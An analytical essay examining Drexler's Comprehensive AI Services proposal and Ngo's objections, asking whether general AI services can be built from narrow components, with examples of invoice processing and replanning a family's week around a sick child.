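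However, choosing a service doesn't supply it with context. In Drexler's proposal, the numbers would encode the kind of task, its subject, the form of the output and constraints such as speed. If Ana asks for help because her son is ill, the numbers could help select a good scheduling service, but the scheduler would still need information about who can look after him. Drexler leaves most of the problem of supplying context to engineering. He calls the degree of integration between components a matter of convenience, and lists deep integration among the topics for further research.

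### A broad reasoner can also be a service

Some tasks seem to need knowledge of many subjects at once. Alexander (2019), in *Book Review*, gives the example of planning a defence against nuclear attack. There are few past cases to train on, so people rely on common sense, which they have presumably built up from thousands of subjects. He reports that Drexler agrees such tasks may need a system that has a fairly complete model of the world, can reason across subjects and can learn as it goes. Drexler still calls that system a service, because it needn't be an agent.

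In the report's main example, Drexler expects the best translation service to draw on psychology, history, chemistry and engineering, although it only translates. A service with a narrow task can therefore have very broad knowledge.

This answer preserves the theory, but if a system that can reason about anything counts as a service, CAIS no longer implies that narrow components are enough. A general service might need one component that understands the whole situation, and Drexler could still be right that the service needs no agent with goals of its own. His argument is mainly about goals and control. It doesn't establish that narrow components are enough, though some people cite it in favour of them.

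### Why services might merge

Ngo (2019) wrote *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* after several conversations with Drexler. He is sympathetic to the prediction that AI services will be able to replace people in most intellectually difficult jobs well before any single system can do nearly everything, but he doubts that the services will stay separate.

His first reason is that many complex tasks don't divide easily. While writing his comments, he had to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind. That impression came from conversations and essays, drew on much of his background knowledge, and changed as he wrote. He couldn't see how to divide the task of understanding an idea between services, or how one service could pass its understanding to another that would write about the idea.

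The second part of that objection is stronger. A summary can't contain everything the writer may need, because the writer discovers some of it only while writing. The writing service could ask follow-up questions, but it would have to understand the idea fairly well to know what to ask. Now a single language model commonly avoids this problem by both reading the sources and writing the essay, which is the arrangement Ngo would have expected.

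Ngo thinks a general system could well have modules, but that requiring people to specify or even understand each module's role would make the system uncompetitive. Drexler's services must have known tasks. Ngo points out that without this requirement, one could call each lobe of the human brain a service.

His second reason is that people use most of the same mental faculties for most of what they do. If many services need the same faculties, building them once, in a single system that can also learn new tasks quickly, is probably more efficient. This seems right for a skill like understanding language, which scheduling, booking and writing messages all require. It is less convincing for the calendar program, which mainly needs to store entries correctly.

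Ngo also expects control to become more concentrated. He argues that combining modules for new tasks takes a broad understanding of the world, so there must be an overseer that has this understanding and may have to follow complicated plans for a long time. He anticipates the reply that the overseer could consist of bounded services. The disagreement would then be about how well such an overseer competes with a unified one. The rebuilt assistants are evidence that breadth is needed, since Amazon and Apple both put broad language models in charge of narrower components. They don't show that an overseer needs lasting goals, because an orchestrator that books Ana's dinner can stop when it has booked the table and told Ben.

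People may also drop out of the process. Ngo's example is a chief executive who can no longer improve on one AI's strategic advice or on how another AI carries it out, and so has no role left. Drexler thinks that AI will take over decisions where speed matters, but that people will keep the strategic ones, because a system that can make excellent decisions can also suggest excellent options. His argument depends on the person still having something to contribute, as Ana often does because she knows things about her family that no program has on record.

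### Will broad models absorb narrow ones?

In a hand-designed pipeline, engineers decide what the speech recogniser passes on, and they may leave out that its transcription of "Thursday" was uncertain. Joint training instead measures the error in the final result and adjusts all the parts to reduce it, including what they pass to one another. If information about uncertain words leads to fewer wrongly scheduled meetings, the parts can learn to pass it on.

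Ngo noted in 2019 that this approach was already beating others on relatively simple tasks, and that learned representations were outperforming hand-designed ones. He thought this was because people don't understand the best ways of organising thought well enough to design them. In principle, if a large enough trainable system could learn to reproduce any hand-designed interface, the best jointly trained system would be at least as good as the best pipeline with the same inputs, because the pipeline is one of the solutions that training could find. But training may not find it, especially when examples of the complete task are scarce. They are scarce in speech translation, where pipelines have remained competitive.

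Drexler also raises the problem that a system trained only on driving may see too few examples to learn how children chase balls, which is rare on roads though common on playgrounds. A component that has learned about people in many settings could supply that knowledge. He also asks what inputs and measure of success anyone could use to train one system for conversation, driving and AI research together, given how hard it was at the time to transfer learning even between similar games.

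Drexler cites a 2017 translation system as evidence that division of labour is natural in intelligent systems. In that system, a managing component sent fragments of each sentence to a few small networks chosen from a pool of thousands. The networks came to specialise in different aspects of text, although no one had assigned them those roles. Drexler is right that division of labour is natural, but training produced both the specialists and the manager. This is how Ngo expects modules to arise, and the example does not support the use of interfaces designed by engineers.

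Drexler's report appeared a month before OpenAI's first paper on GPT-2, an early large language model. When he reviewed the report in 2023, he thought its abstract model still fitted well, although the technology had developed very differently from anything he had anticipated. He had expected specialised systems to provide specialised services, but a single language model could translate, summarise, write code and answer medical questions.

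Drexler made his largest concession on complexity. His 2019 report argues that packing general abilities into one agent makes them harder to build. Language models showed how one system could hold a broad range of abilities, and he accepted that this weakened his argument considerably, though not decisively. He also thought general agents might be easier to develop than he had believed.

In his revised view, general ability makes specialisation easier, because developers can give a broad model a focused role through further training or written instructions. He expected the most versatile services to interpret what people want and coordinate other models. He also thought it very likely that the best general language systems would use several models even for language tasks. The first version of GPT-5 in ChatGPT, which had a router and two models, fits that prediction, as does Siri AI.

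But in the revised view, the coordinating model has much of the breadth that Ngo said an overseer would need. Many of the components around it may be copies of the same broad model with different instructions. Separate roles still make the system easier to inspect, but it is no longer evidence that narrow abilities can be combined into a general one.

Broad models can learn skills such as translating or recognising a date, but learning doesn't give them a user's current records or permission to open Ben's calendar. Ana's calendar program will therefore probably outlast several generations of language models, while a component that only sorts requests by intent may become largely unnecessary.

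### Access, shared state and understanding

The claim that something in a service must "see the whole situation" can mean three different things:

- Access. Each component can get the facts it needs for its part of the work.
- Shared state. The service keeps one current record of facts and decisions, and all the components use it.
- Understanding. Some component can work out what a fact means for the task even if no engineer prepared for that kind of fact.

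Converting and filing invoices needs the first two but almost none of the third. Suppose a company receives 400 invoices a month as scanned pages. One component reads the text, a second puts the supplier, invoice number, date and amounts into fields, and a third files the result. The second component needs access to the list of suppliers. Simple arithmetic catches many reading errors. If the fields give a net amount of 1,000 euros, tax of 190 and a total of 1,790, at least one amount is wrong, because the net amount and tax add up to 1,190.

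The service also needs a shared register of invoices it has already filed, since a supplier may send the same invoice by email and by post. If two copies arrive together, two workers may check the register, find nothing and each file a copy. Software can prevent this by letting only one worker at a time claim a given supplier's invoice number.

No component has to know what the company does or why it bought anything. Engineers can divide the task cleanly because they can list the relevant facts in advance. In terms of Heng's theorem, two invoices with identical fields belong in the same place, however else they differ. A few invoices won't follow this rule, such as one with a handwritten note saying it replaces last month's, and the service can send those to a person.

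Rearranging a family's week when someone falls ill is different. On Monday morning, Ana's son Leo has a fever, and the doctor wants him at home until Friday. Ana has an important meeting on Thursday. Her husband Tom is due to travel on Wednesday and return on Thursday evening. Ana's mother usually looks after Leo on Wednesdays, but on Sunday she wrote that her chemotherapy had started and she had to be careful.

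Here too, the service first needs access to the relevant information. The mother's message is on Ana's phone, and the terms of Tom's hotel booking are in his email. He can cancel free of charge until six this evening, but a service without the booking terms might wait until Tuesday to suggest cancelling.

Suppose the service has all of this, but Ana and Tom each have their own agent. Ana's agent keeps her meeting because it assumes Tom will cancel his trip. Tom's agent keeps the trip because it assumes Ana will work from home. Each plan is reasonable by itself, but together they leave Leo alone on Thursday. A shared timetable and a rule that an adult must be at home would reveal the conflict, and neither requires understanding illness.

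The timetable wouldn't show the problem with Wednesday, because Ana's mother is free then, is an adult, and has looked after Leo many times. To find the problem, a component has to connect her message with Leo's fever and infer that an infection could be dangerous for her. Putting the message in the shared record doesn't help if every component reads only the fields for dates and places.

| Part of the work | Access to facts | Shared state | Understanding |
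|---|---|---|---|
| Reading the amounts on an invoice | The page | No | No |
| Rejecting a second copy of an invoice | Supplier and number | Yes | No |
| Cancelling Tom's hotel once he has decided | The booking | No | No |
| Keeping an adult at home every day | Both parents' plans | Yes | No |
| Realising that Ana's mother shouldn't come | Her message and Leo's fever | Not sufficient | Yes |

If engineers added a field for a babysitter's health, the service would handle this case without understanding it, much as a field for death would have helped MYCIN with cholera. But the next difficult week might depend on a neighbour's new job or an argument between two children. Even 12 commitments in a week form 66 pairs that might affect each other, often for reasons other than time. Narrow components can be enough for a task when most of the deciding facts are of kinds that engineers can foresee,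 which is true of processing invoices but mostly not of planning a family's week.

The family's task needs something with broad understanding to read the relevant facts together when somebody chooses a plan, but that still doesn't have to be one component that does everything or keeps running all week. Separate programs can then cancel the hotel and move the meeting. Two broad agents could also work out a plan by exchanging messages, but Ana's agent would have to guess that a remark about chemotherapy matters to Tom's travel plans. Ana could also provide the understanding herself. If a service showed her the week on one page, with her mother's message beside it, she could rule out Wednesday immediately.

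### What evidence would favour each side?

Researchers could separate the three needs by changing one thing at a time. They would first run the service on a large set of disrupted weeks. Then they would give each component every relevant fact, add a shared timetable with checks, and replace the coordinating model with a stronger one, rerunning the same weeks after each change. The drop in failures at each step would show roughly how much that need mattered, though the order of the steps could affect the result.

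The case for building general services from narrow components would be stronger if the last step made little difference, even in weeks unlike any the engineers had prepared for. It would also be stronger if a team of specialists with a simple coordinator matched one broad model at the same cost. If the last step made the largest difference, and its effect grew in more unusual weeks, some component would need broad understanding. A broad model that calls a calendar program wouldn't favour either view, because it is consistent with both.

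Existing results are mixed. Kim and colleagues' teams did poorly in Minecraft, which fits Ngo's point about tasks that resist division. But strong workers helped their web research teams more than a strong orchestrator did, so broad ability isn't always most valuable in the central component. In the failed runs that Wang, Wen and colleagues examined, evidence went unused, which suggests that better access to evidence alone would not have been enough.

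Companies' choices over several years would also be useful evidence. Apple's move to a more uniform architecture for Siri fits the view that broad systems absorb narrow ones, though Apple replaced its models at the same time. The case for joint training will get stronger if companies keep removing specialist components as their models improve, and success rates rise when they do. Drexler's original picture will look more accurate than it does now if companies keep adding specialists that outperform the broad model at the same price.
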